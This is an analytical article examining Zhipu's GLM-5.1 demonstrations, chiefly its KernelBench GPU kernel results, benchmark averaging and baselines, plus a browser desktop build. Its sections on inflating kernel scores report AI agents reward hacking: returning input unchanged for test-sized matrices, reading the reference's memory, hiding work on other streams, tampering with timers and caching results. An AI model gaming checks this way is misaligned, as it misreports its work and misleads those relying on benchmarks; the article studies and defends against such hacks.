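So there is no fair way yet to rank GLM-5.1's program among these libraries. A proper test would put hnswlib or FAISS behind the same web interface on the same machine, tune it to 95% recall and send it the same load. 21,500 QPS is a plausible speed for a competent search program on a good server, but without such a test, nothing supports calling it a record outside the coding challenge.

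### One run at an unknown cost

All of this rests on one reported run. Language models normally choose their output partly at random, so a second run from the same empty functions would take a different path. It might find clustered search at iteration 20, or try a graph index and keep it, or get stuck. If n runs end at speeds x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the usual estimate of their variance is

s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / (n − 1).

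With n = 1, the sample variance is 0/0, so a single run gives no estimate of the spread. It is also unclear whether Zhipu made only one attempt or chose this one from several. Even three runs would show whether 21,500 QPS is typical.

Zhipu has not reported what the run cost, but the prices in *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* allow a rough estimate. A million tokens cost $1.40 as new input, $0.26 as input cached from an earlier call, and $4.40 as output. Suppose each of 6,000 calls reused 80,000 tokens of context, added 2,000 new ones and produced 1,000 tokens of output. The total would be about $170 if all the reused context were cached and about $700 if none were. These token counts are guesses, and the totals exclude rent for the test machine.

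Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens, about 3.6 times as much as GLM-5.1, so a matching Claude run might have cost between several hundred and a few thousand dollars. Price probably isn't why that cell of the table is empty, because the GPU comparison allowed each model up to 50 × 1,200 = 60,000 turns, about ten times the number of tool calls in the database run.

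## The GPU kernel run and its 3.6-fold speedup

In the GPU run, Zhipu gave two of its own models and two of Anthropic's the same 50 problems and the same limit on turns. GLM-5.1 came second, making neural networks run 3.6 times as fast as their reference code on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them run 4.2 times as fast. This is the best evidence Zhipu offers of how GLM-5.1 compares on long tasks, because neither of the other demonstrations tested rival models under the same limits. The database comparison, for example, didn't show what Claude could do with more turns.

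### Where a GPU loses time

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and carries out one or more operations of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices or replacing every negative number with zero. A network may run hundreds of kernels in sequence to process a single input. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, an article by a PyTorch engineer, divides the time this takes into arithmetic, moving data to and from memory, and overhead. Faster arithmetic does not speed up a kernel that is limited by memory transfers, so a programmer has to know which of the three takes the most time.

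*KernelBench v0.1*, a post from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the group behind the benchmark Zhipu used, works through an example on the H100, the NVIDIA chip in Zhipu's test. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations, or at least 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of 990 trillion per second. Reading the two matrices and writing the result takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed.

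By contrast, replacing the negative numbers in the result with zero requires only trivial arithmetic, but the kernel still has to read and write the whole matrix. This takes about 0.02 milliseconds, a seventh of the time for the multiplication, and nearly all of it goes into moving data.

Programmers avoid much of this traffic by fusing operations. Suppose a network adds a constant to each of 100 million 32-bit numbers (400 MB) and then sets the negative ones to zero. With two kernels, the first reads the numbers and writes the sums, and the second reads the sums and writes the result. A fused kernel reads each number once, does both steps while the number is on the chip, and writes it once. At the H100's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second:

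two kernels: 4 × 400 MB / 3.35 TB/s ≈ 0.48 ms

one fused kernel: 2 × 400 MB / 3.35 TB/s ≈ 0.24 ms

The result is the same in half the time.

Fusion also reduces overhead, because the computer's main processor needs several microseconds to launch each kernel. If a network runs 200 small kernels that each do 2 microseconds of work, and each launch takes 5 microseconds, the launches take 1 millisecond and the work takes only 0.4, so the GPU sits idle 60% of the time. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) describes an extreme case of fusion, in which a single kernel does a small language model's entire computation for one token. On an H100, the kernel ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems.

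The remaining source of waste is slow or unnecessary arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores, but 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. A language model wrote a kernel that skipped the multiplications by zero and ran 13 times as fast as the standard code.

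### KernelBench and its third level

KernelBench has 250 problems in three main levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, and Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse. Level 3, which Zhipu used, has 50 whole networks. These include the image-recognition networks MobileNet and VGG, the small language model MiniGPT, and Mamba, which processes sequences differently from GPT models.

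For each problem, the model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a faster replacement with the same outputs. It may use any programming language and choose which operations to rewrite and which to leave alone. The test program then runs both versions on random inputs of a fixed size, compares the outputs and calculates

speedup = running time of the reference / running time of the replacement.

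In their own tests, Ouyang and colleagues checked each replacement on five random inputs and timed it 100 times. The timings varied by less than 3%, so measurement noise matters little for differences as large as those between Zhipu's models.

MobileNet leaves much more room for improvement than VGG. It has many light layers, so memory traffic and kernel launches take up much of its running time. VGG spends most of its time in a few large convolutions, for which PyTorch already calls code that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned. If those convolutions took 80% of VGG's time and no one could speed them up, removing all the other work would make the network only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) similarly finds that models can beat standard PyTorch code where fusion saves memory traffic, but have much less success where arithmetic limits speed.

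Launch overhead may also matter more at Level 3 than at the lower levels. Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of Level 1 and 2 problems finished within microseconds on an H100, so launch overhead could account for most of the measured time. The lab enlarged those problems until they took between 1 and 15 milliseconds, but it doesn't describe doing the same for Level 3.

Early models did badly on Level 3 problems, which are whole networks. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests of February 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, beat the reference on 12% of these problems with a single attempt. DeepSeek R1 beat it on only 2% with a single attempt, but on 18% when it could revise its code over ten turns using error messages and timing profiles. Zhipu allowed GLM-5.1 1,200 turns.

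### Zhipu's set-up

Each problem ran in its own Docker container, a sealed-off software environment, with one H100 and a limit of 1,200 turns. According to Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026), an account of Zhipu's launch post, the replacement's outputs had to match the reference within an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.0001. In PyTorch's usual test, this means that for every number in the output,

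|new − reference| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |reference|.

If the reference value is 2, the new value may differ by up to 0.0003. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives the same tolerance as KernelBench's standard.

The reference code ran in PyTorch's default "eager" mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. The individual kernels are often excellent, but eager mode doesn't fuse them. VentureBeat reports that the reference and the replacement ran in separate CUDA contexts, which keep their GPU memory apart. Zhipu also had Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 audit the solutions for cheating.

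All four models had the same turn limit, but they may have used different amounts of computation. One model may reason at length before each tool call or combine several edits into one, while another takes small steps. The accounts of the run omit each model's token count and reasoning settings. The comparison is still much fairer than the one in the database run.

### The results

The Decoder describes Zhipu's chart of the four models' progress. Lushbinary and Novita AI, a cloud company that sells access to GLM-5.1, also relay figures for torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler. The third column below shows how long a job that takes 100 milliseconds in eager mode would take at each speedup.

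| Model or compiler | Mean speedup over eager mode | Time for a 100 ms job | Progress over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2× | 24 ms | Still improving at the end |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.6× | 28 ms | Still improving after 1,000 turns |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8× | 36 ms | Tapered off, somewhat later than GLM-5 |
| GLM-5 | 2.6× | 38 ms | Levelled off early |
| torch.compile, strongest setting | 1.49× | 67 ms | Not applicable |
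| torch.compile, default | 1.15× | 87 ms | Not applicable |

GLM-5.1's programs were about 38% faster than GLM-5's, a large gain for two months of further work on the same architecture. It also overtook Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's programs were another 17% faster, so the run doesn't support the idea that GLM-5.1 leads at long optimisation tasks.

The GPU run, unlike the database run, has no published list of the changes GLM-5.1 made. A 3.6-fold speedup removes 72% of the running time. A network like VGG could hardly gain that much without faster arithmetic in its heaviest layers, but fusing operations and launching fewer kernels might be enough for a network of many small operations. It is unclear how much each kind of change contributed.

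### How to average 50 speedups

Zhipu's figures are geometric means. The geometric mean of n speedups is the n-th root of their product:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n).

If five problems have speedups of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 50, the ordinary average is 11.6, although four of the five programs only doubled in speed. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, 800, or about 3.8, which is much closer to the typical result. It also treats gains and losses evenly. If one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the geometric mean is 1, while the ordinary average is 1.25.

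The choice of average affects published results too. *LLM4LLM* (2026), a paper on agents that optimise GPU code, compares several systems on Level 2 of KernelBench and lists an ordinary average of 1.36 and a geometric mean of 1.21 for one of them, the AI CUDA Engineer.

Very large speedups still count for something. Lushbinary reports that Zhipu capped each speedup at 50. If one problem out of 50 reaches the cap instead of staying at 1, it multiplies the mean by

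50^(1/50) ≈ 1.08,

a rise of about 8%. Ten such problems multiply it by

50^(10/50) ≈ 2.19,

so they more than double it. A mean of 3.6 could therefore come from 50 networks that each run 3.6 times as fast, or from ten at the cap and forty that run only about 1.9 times as fast. The second result would be much less useful to someone with a typical network.

Claude Opus 4.6's 17% lead over GLM-5.1 could come from just two problems, since moving two from a speedup of 1 to the cap would raise a model's mean by that much. The lead may well be spread over more problems, but the means alone aren't enough to tell.

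### The speedup over a compiler

Eager mode is KernelBench's usual baseline, but a programmer who wants faster code would first try torch.compile, which usually takes one extra line. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) explains that torch.compile records the program's operations as a graph, fuses them where it can and generates new code. Its strongest setting, max-autotune, also tests several versions of important kernels and keeps the fastest. *Dr. Kernel* calls compiled code a substantially stronger and more practical baseline, because trivial changes that beat eager mode usually don't beat compiled code.

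Geometric means make the conversion easy. The ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios, so if all of Zhipu's figures cover the same 50 problems, GLM-5.1's speedup over the strongest compiler setting is

3.6 / 1.49 ≈ 2.4.

The same calculation gives 2.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.7 for GLM-5. For GLM-5.1, 2.4 is the better measure of what its work would add for a careful programmer. That is still a large gain, but it takes more effort to obtain, because the compiler needs no language model, while GLM-5.1 could take up to 1,200 turns per network. GLM-5.1's code also only had to work for one input size. The effort would be worthwhile mainly for networks that run very often.

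Other groups' agents have gained much less over the compiler. Poddar and colleagues at Red Hat built a system around Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tested it on an H200, a chip closely related to the H100. On Level 3, the system's code ran only 1.07 times as fast as torch.compile with max-autotune, and it was more than 3% faster on just 11 of the 50 networks. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in Zhipu's comparison. They report speedups of 1.52 times over eager mode and 1.10 times over the compiler, excluding the 12% of problems on which the model produced no correct solution. Zhipu reports a speedup of 2.8 times over eager mode for the same model.

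Several differences in set-up could explain such a gap. Dai and colleagues allowed 200 turns instead of 1,200. They also blocked the agents from using many of PyTorch's ready-made functions, so a model couldn't keep a well-tuned convolution and just improve the code around it. And they used H20 chips, which have far less arithmetic power than an H100 but slightly more memory bandwidth, so saving memory traffic helps less. The gap could also come from known weaknesses of the benchmark, which can reward code that isn't really faster. Whatever the cause, a Level 3 score depends heavily on the set-up, so GLM-5.1's 3.6 is comparable only with the other scores from Zhipu's own run.

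That test also included an older Zhipu model, GLM-4.6, which solved 54% of the Level 3 problems. Its correct programs ran at 0.83 times the speed of eager mode on average. The set-ups differ too much to measure the progress from that result to GLM-5's 2.6-fold speedup, but Zhipu's models had clearly become much better at this kind of work before GLM-5.1.

### Which models kept improving

Progress slowed for all four models as the run went on, but at different points. GLM-5 improved quickly and then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving somewhat longer before its gains tapered off. GLM-5.1 was still finding improvements after 1,000 turns, and Claude Opus 4.6 still had room to improve when its run reached the limit.

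This is the best support for Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.1 overcame its predecessor's plateau. The two models have the same architecture and had the same number of turns, so if the harness and settings were also the same, the difference must come from training. The improvement isn't unique to GLM-5.1, since Anthropic's newer model also kept improving for longer than its predecessor. Anthropic's mean speedup rose from 2.8-fold to 4.2-fold between models, while Zhipu's rose from 2.6-fold to 3.6-fold.

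GLM-5's curve may have flattened because the model kept trying ideas that didn't work, or because it treated its programs as finished and stopped. A harness that prompted it to continue could fix the second problem without new training. The accounts of the run don't describe what happened when a model stopped before its 1,200 turns were up.

A few programs can also be enough to raise the average late in the run. If one network's speedup went from 2 to 8 after turn 1,000, the mean over all 50 would rise by 2.8%, even if the other 49 had already stopped improving. To show that GLM-5.1 stays productive in general, Zhipu would have to report how many of the 50 programs became faster late in the run.

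Zhipu appears to have released neither the kernels nor the 50 individual speedups. Each model's 50 speedups would show whether a few networks near the cap produced most of the average, and on how many problems GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6. If the kernels were also available, anyone with access to an H100 could repeat the timings and test the kernels on new inputs.

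## How far the kernel speedups can be trusted

GLM-5.1's 3.6-fold speedup probably reflects real improvements, but it may well overstate what a careful programmer would gain. The reference programs may have been slower than necessary, and correcting for that would lower all four models' scores. Cheating is a smaller worry, because Zhipu had models from two other companies audit every solution.

### Ways to inflate a kernel score

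A kernel test compares outputs and running times but can't directly check that a program did the work, so an agent may find a way to do less work and still pass. Raising a score without doing the task it is meant to measure is called reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because an agent that keeps whichever program scores best will keep a flawed one if it scores well.

*KernelBench-Verified* reports an extreme case from Level 1, where the task was to replace the negative numbers in a matrix with zero. The test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the input itself. GPT-5.5 scored a 374-fold speedup with a program that returned the matrix unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and ran an ordinary kernel otherwise.

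A little arithmetic exposes the trick. The matrix has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, or 6.4 GB, and an honest kernel has to read it all and write as much again. On the H200 chip used in that test, this takes at least

2 × 6.4 GB / 4.8 TB/s ≈ 2.7 ms.

For an honest kernel to be 374 times as fast as the reference, the reference would have had to take a full second.

Other shortcuts work on almost any problem. An agent can calculate with 16-bit numbers where the reference uses 32 bits, then convert the result back. This loses some accuracy but can be much faster.

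A kernel can also store its answer on the first timed run and return the copy on later runs, as a vector database could with repeated queries. Scaling Intelligence Lab describes kernels that calculated nothing. The test read their output from the memory that the reference had used, which still held the reference's correct answer.

The timer can also miss some of the work. A GPU can handle several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. If the timer covers only the default stream and the kernel puts its work on another, the measured time is too short. Some agents have replaced the timing function with one that returns lower numbers.

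### How often agents do this

The best figures come from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 GPU problems taken from 124 AI models. The team had agents rewrite the reference programs for speed over several rounds to obtain strong baselines. Their checks rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions (14.5%).

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
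|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampering with timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work on a stream outside the timer | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored results | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

These shares cover every version the agents submitted, including many that would never have become the final answer, so they do not mean that about seven of GLM-5.1's 50 programs were cheats. They do show that a kernel benchmark without such checks would be unreliable.

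Lin and colleagues used several defences. The test program gave each run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses, so that a kernel could not recognise them and return a stored answer, and checked that the timing functions were unchanged. A language model read every submission, and people reviewed any program before it became a baseline. Finally, the team calculated the shortest time the hardware would need for each problem and treated any kernel that beat this limit as suspicious, which would have caught the 374-fold speedup immediately.

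### Zhipu's audit

Zhipu had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each audit every solution at high reasoning settings. According to Lushbinary, the audits checked that each solution did not exploit peculiarities of the benchmark, worked on arbitrary new inputs, and kept all its computation on the default stream. Zhipu counted the lower speedup from the two audits, capped at 50.

The separate CUDA contexts that VentureBeat mentions also prevented one form of cheating without the auditors' help. A kernel that did no computation could not pass by returning the reference's answer, because it could not read the reference's memory.

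The cap only partly protects the mean. A 374-fold speedup that got past both auditors would still raise it by 8%, compared with 13% without the cap.

It is unclear how Zhipu scored programs that failed its audit. Suppose five of GLM-5.1's 50 programs failed and the other 45 had a geometric mean speedup of 4.2. Counting each failure as a speedup of 1 would lower the mean to about 3.6, while leaving the failures out would keep it at 4.2.

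Claude Opus 4.6 was both a contestant and an auditor, so it reviewed its own solutions. A model may miss its own mistakes when it reviews code it wrote. That would favour Claude, whose 4.2-fold speedup was the highest, though GPT-5.4's separate audit should limit the effect. It gives no reason to think GLM-5.1's score is too high.

*KernelBench-Verified* includes a similar audit, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged 453 kernels that had already passed stricter tests and still ran faster than the reference.

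| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges objected | 6 |
| Only GPT-5.5 objected | 34 |
| Only Claude objected | 8 |
| Neither objected | 405 |

A manual review of the six kernels that both judges flagged found that four were real hacks and two were legitimate. One of the hacks came from a Level 3 problem in which a network scales each of 32 vectors to length 1, joins them, and scales the result to length 1. Gemini 3 Flash's kernel did not compute the length of the joined vector and divided by √32 instead. This is correct unless one of the 32 vectors is zero or nearly zero, which never happened in the tests. Both judges identified this assumption in the code.

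However, agreement between the judges was poor. The eight kernels that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance, so GPT-5.5 missed eight real errors. Most of GPT-5.5's own 34 objections concerned the handling of unusual values, such as the "not a number" code that an invalid calculation produces. Zhipu's rule of taking the lower speedup is sensible because one judge's objection should be enough to lower a score, though the rule may also penalise some legitimate programs.

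Reading the code is a good way to find stored results, extra streams and branches that recognise the test, but subtle numerical errors are harder to see. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) describes a kernel with a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. The kernel passed every test during the search but gave wrong answers on a setting the search had not measured.

The auditors could have found more such errors by running the programs on new inputs. Zhipu had a lower speedup to choose, which suggests that each audit produced its own measurement, but the published accounts don't explain the procedure.

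### A fairer baseline and hidden tests

An audit can confirm that a program is correct, but a slow reference still inflates the measured speedup. In July 2026, researchers at Meta and Stanford published *KernelBench-Verified*, which changes both the reference and the tests.

The new reference uses TF32, a mode in which NVIDIA chips multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers on their fast tensor cores. TF32 keeps the range of a 32-bit number but only about three decimal digits of precision, which is enough for most neural networks. It can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, and a PyTorch user can turn it on with one line of code. KernelBench's original reference leaves TF32 off, so an agent can score a large speedup by turning it on, without writing a better kernel.

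The hidden tests run each kernel on the original inputs and on three copies with the values multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that fails on any of these is excluded from the results. Multiplying by −1 exposes GPT-5.5's matrix trick because the correct output is then all zeros. The tests keep the input dimensions the same because a program that uses them to detect the test could otherwise run its legitimate code and pass.

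The researchers tested seven models on H200 chips. Each model had five independent attempts at every problem, without feedback, and the fastest correct attempt counted. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5 had the best mean speedup across all three levels, at 1.43. With the TF32 reference and the hidden tests, its mean fell to 0.88 and no model reached 1, so every model's kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

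| Model | Mean speedup, all levels | Mean speedup, Level 3 | Level 3 problems made faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.76 | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 24% |

No GLM model was included, and GPT-5.5's drop can't be used to correct GLM-5.1's score. That drop was measured across all three levels, on kernels written without feedback, whereas GLM-5.1 had up to 1,200 turns on each Level 3 problem to compile, measure and revise its code. An agent with that much feedback should get much higher scores than those in the table.

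The direction of the baseline correction is clear, though. If Zhipu's reference ran without TF32, as is standard for KernelBench, turning it on would lower the 3.6. For each network,

speedup over the TF32 reference = speedup over the old reference × (time of the TF32 reference / time of the old reference).

The last factor depends only on the reference programs. If every model has a score for all 50 networks, the correction multiplies all their geometric means by the same number, apart from small effects of the cap. The slow reference therefore inflates the headline speedup but hardly affects the comparison between models. GLM-5.1 would still be about 38% ahead of GLM-5 and behind Claude Opus 4.6.

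The correction may be smaller on Level 3 than elsewhere. In *KernelBench-Verified*, at least one model's speedup fell by half or more after the switch to TF32 on 37 of the 100 Level 2 problems, but on only six of the 50 Level 3 problems. This count excludes smaller losses, and Zhipu's programs might depend on TF32 more or less than the programs tested there.

GLM-5.1's advantage of about 2.4-fold over PyTorch's compiler could shrink as well. If Zhipu also ran the compiler without TF32, a programmer who used the compiler with TF32 turned on would start from faster code than either of Zhipu's baselines.

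Hidden tests would probably make less difference. Across all seven models, they exposed faulty kernels on only two of the 50 Level 3 problems, and Zhipu's auditors were already looking for such faults. Removing a faulty program would lower the 3.6 if the program was fast and raise it if it was slow. But an agent that gets hundreds of rounds of feedback has more chances to find a loophole than one that gets a single attempt.

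A faster kernel can also use more memory, which may leave a program too large to fit on the GPU. Neither Zhipu's scores nor the original benchmark takes memory use into account. On Level 3, GPT-5.5's kernels had a peak memory use about 14% higher than PyTorch's on average.

The same research also offers some evidence that models make real gains. When the team switched both the reference and the kernels to a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached a speedup of 1.63 on Level 2 and 1.12 on Level 3. Multiplications take less time in that format, so fusing the smaller operations around them saves a larger share of the total time.

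### Does a tolerance of 0.0001 rule out lower precision?

Zhipu's tolerance, 0.0001 plus 0.01% of the value, excludes some uses of lower precision but not all.

FP16, a common 16-bit format, keeps about three decimal digits, as does TF32. Rounding a number to either format can change it by up to about 0.05%. For an output near 3, the error can reach 0.00098, while Zhipu's rule allows only 0.0004. A program that rounded many outputs of that size to either format would almost certainly fail.

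For an output near 0.3, the largest rounding error is 0.00012 and the test allows 0.00013, so this rounding alone would never cause a failure. The fixed part of the tolerance makes the test very loose for small numbers. If a network spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, each output is 0.001 and could be off by 10% without failing. Errors from earlier layers also affect the result, and they may grow or partly cancel before they reach the output.

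Another weakness is that the networks in KernelBench have untrained weights. *KernelBench-Verified* found that some of them, mostly on Level 3, produce nearly the same output for different random inputs. A program that largely ignored its input might therefore pass on such a network. The outputs changed once the researchers rescaled the inputs, which is a good reason to use their hidden tests.

For other programs, a tolerance of 0.0001 is too strict. The researchers estimate that rounding in a chain of long sums can produce an error of about 0.0006 even when the code does all its arithmetic in 32 bits, so they used 0.001. When they tried 0.0001 on Level 3, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82% of the problems instead of 92%, but its mean speedup rose from 0.80 to 0.86 because the kernels that failed had been slower than average. A stricter test can therefore raise a model's mean speedup if failed kernels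 are left out of the mean.

Whether lower precision counts as cheating also depends on the rules. Lin and colleagues allow it when a kernel's inputs and outputs keep the required format and the results stay within a tight tolerance, since some problems don't need full 32-bit accuracy. No public record shows how Zhipu's auditors treated it. If GLM-5.1 did use TF32 in some networks, those programs did run faster, but one line of PyTorch code could have produced part of the gain.

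### Kernels that fail on other settings

A kernel that is correct and fast in the test can still be slow elsewhere. Gallego found that 16 of 53 improved kernels (30%) lost their gains or gave wrong answers on a setting not used in the search.

The experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks, run on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model proposed a new kernel, and the harness kept it if it scored better on a few measured settings, such as certain input sizes. After the last round, the harness ran the final kernel once on the held-out setting. A kernel counted as improved if it beat the starting version by at least 5%.

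Nine of the 16 failures came from kernels tuned to the measured settings in ways that hurt performance on others. In two more, the kernel gave wrong answers outside those settings, and in three it used a strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes. The remaining two were harmless because the hardware was already at its limit on the held-out setting.

In one task, a setting called the degree was 2 in every measurement. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, and its kernel ran 8.1 times as fast as the starting kernel. On the held-out setting, with degree 3, it ran at 0.9 times the starting kernel's speed. The instructions had forbidden building such values into the code as constants. Opus 4.7's kernel instead read the degree while running and checked whether it was 2, which complied with the instructions.

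Code review would easily find that check, but some failures are harder to spot. Another Opus 4.7 kernel had no special branch and ran 2.1 times as fast on the measured setting. On the held-out setting, it needed more of the chip's fastest storage than was available and ran at a third of its original speed.

The 30% may understate the problem, because some task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out setting. Four kernels passed with a special path for that setting, and Gallego counts them as successes. Gallego then reran the affected tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, the special paths disappeared, and one GPT-5.5 result fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68.

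For GLM-5.1, the finding matters mostly to people who might use the kernels. Specialising for KernelBench's one input size per network is a normal way to write fast GPU code, and *KernelBench-Verified* accepts it. One of the two kernels cleared in its manual review was for a Level 3 transformer and handled vectors of only up to 128 numbers, the size used in the test, although the network's default was 512. GLM-5.1's kernels could also depend on their test sizes, and their scores would still be valid, but a user with other sizes might have to run the whole optimisation again.

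Gallego also proves how much a score can be trusted after repeated feedback. Suppose the harness measures each program on N randomly chosen settings and returns k yes-or-no answers during the search. With probability 1 − β, no program's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

r = B × √(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)),

where B is the range of possible scores. After ten answers, a guarantee that r is at most a tenth of B, with 95% confidence, takes about 530 settings. After 1,200 answers, the number of turns GLM-5.1 had for each problem, it takes about 42,000. This is a worst case, and the actual inflation may be far smaller. But longer runs need larger tests, or a final check on inputs that the agent has never used.

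### Evidence of real gains

Agents can write fast kernels under supervision this strict. In the NVIDIA project, the solutions that passed the checks had a median score of 0.732, on a scale where 0.5 means as fast as the PyTorch reference and 1 means as fast as the hardware allows. By the benchmark's formula, that score means closing about 63% of the gap between the reference and the hardware limit.

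An outside contest gives further support. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that their University of Washington team won three awards in a field of 245 submissions. Entrants to the contest, held at a conference on machine-learning systems, submitted kernels that language models use to generate text, and the organisers judged their correctness and speed on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

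Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote every line of the team's kernels. They began with a simple version that gave correct results, translated it into CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language, and repeatedly measured and revised it. In the two entries that took a first and a third place, the agents also decided what to try next. In the entry that came second, people gave short directions, such as which bottleneck to look at, without opening the code.

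Kamahori and colleagues call their results one data point, and they give no speedups that can be compared with Zhipu's. The two fully automatic entries competed in a category for agents, so their awards don't show that they beat the best human programmers. Still, much of GLM-5.1's gain is plausibly real, since other models succeeded in the contest with the same loop of writing, measuring and revising. Kamahori and colleagues published all five of their kernels, so anyone with a Blackwell GPU can time them.

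## The eight-hour desktop run

For the third demonstration, Zhipu asked GLM-5.1 to build a Linux-style desktop environment as a web application. The result is a web page that looks and behaves like a desktop, with a taskbar, windows and programs to open, but it is not an operating system.

On a real Linux computer, the desktop is a group of programs running on top of the operating system. A window manager places and moves the windows, a compositor combines them into the picture on the screen, and the file browser reads the disk. In a web imitation, a window is a rectangle on a page, and code in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, moves it when the user drags its title bar. The files are usually made up and stored in the browser. If the user types a command in the terminal to list them, the page looks up their names and prints them.

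For security reasons, browsers don't let a page see which programs are running on the computer or change its network settings. Yet GLM-5.1's desktop has a system monitor and, according to Zhipu's announcement, *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, a manager for VPNs (encrypted network connections). Unless a server behind the page handled these tasks, the monitor could show little more than made-up figures, and the VPN manager couldn't connect to anything. Programs like these can look finished without working, which is acceptable in an imitation desktop.

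Browser desktops existed before this run. Willison's *WebAssembly in my Browser Desktop Environment* describes daedalOS, a Windows-style desktop by the developer Dustin Brett that bundles existing software, including an emulator that runs Doom. In February 2026, two months before GLM-5.1's release, Leiter (2026) published the source and a live version of a web-based Linux desktop environment without having written any of its code. An AI-written web desktop was therefore not new, but Zhipu claims that GLM-5.1 worked on one for eight hours without help.

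### How much help GLM-5.1 had at the start

Novita AI relays that GLM-5.1 received no starter code, design mock-ups or feedback along the way. Zhipu's announcement gives a slightly different account, in which someone drew an "architecture blueprint" during the day and gave it to GLM-5.1 before bedtime, and the system was ready by morning.

The blueprint may just mean the prompt. But if it was a real document that listed the programs and explained how they should share files and windows, a person had already done much of the planning, and Novita AI's claim that the model decided the whole roadmap itself would be wrong. Publishing the complete prompt would settle this.

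### The loop

Zhipu's harness kept GLM-5.1 working past the point where a coding agent would normally stop. After each round, the model reviewed its output for missing features, rough styling and broken interactions, then started another round to deal with them.

Suppose the first round produces a taskbar and one window. The review shows that the window can't be resized and that there is no way to look at files, so the next round adds resizing and a file browser. The next review shows that clicking on a text file does nothing, so the model writes a text editor. Each addition creates more to check. The editor, for example, has to save files where the file browser and the terminal can find them.

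GLM-5.1 accepts only text, so it could not look at a screenshot of its desktop. It could read the code that sets colours and positions, or run a script that opens the page and reports measurements. From either, it could calculate that an 800-pixel-wide window starting 300 pixels from the left edge extends 76 pixels past the right edge of a 1,024-pixel-wide screen. Zhipu could also have had another model describe screenshots. The accounts of the run mention none of these methods, although the choice affects what a review could catch. For example, an ugly combination of colours is much harder to find in code than a missing button.

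Zhipu says that no person tested or reviewed the code during the run, and that the code passed some regression tests GLM-5.1 wrote to check that older features still worked after a change. Such tests are valuable here because a mistake in the window manager could break every program at once. However, the same model wrote the code and the tests, so any misunderstanding of how a feature should work is probably in both.

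### What eight hours produced

The run took more than 1,200 steps, or one about every 24 seconds. By Zhipu's account, the first meaningful result appeared after 20 minutes, which at that pace is about 50 steps. Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 Built a Full Linux Desktop in 8 Hours* (2026) divides the rest into stages:

| Stage | What the desktop had |
|---|---|
| Early | A taskbar and a simple window |
| Middle | A file browser, terminal and text editor, and windows that users could drag, resize and minimise |
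| Late | A system monitor, calculator and games, more consistent styling, and fixes for unusual cases |

Zhipu's announcement adds a status bar, the VPN manager, support for Chinese fonts and a games library.

Lushbinary calls this an hour-by-hour progression but gives no times. The omission is serious because Zhipu itself says that the hard part of a long run is making the eighth hour useful. If the calculator and the games were ready after three hours, the other five may have gone into small adjustments. A major program added in the last hour would make the claim of eight useful hours much stronger.

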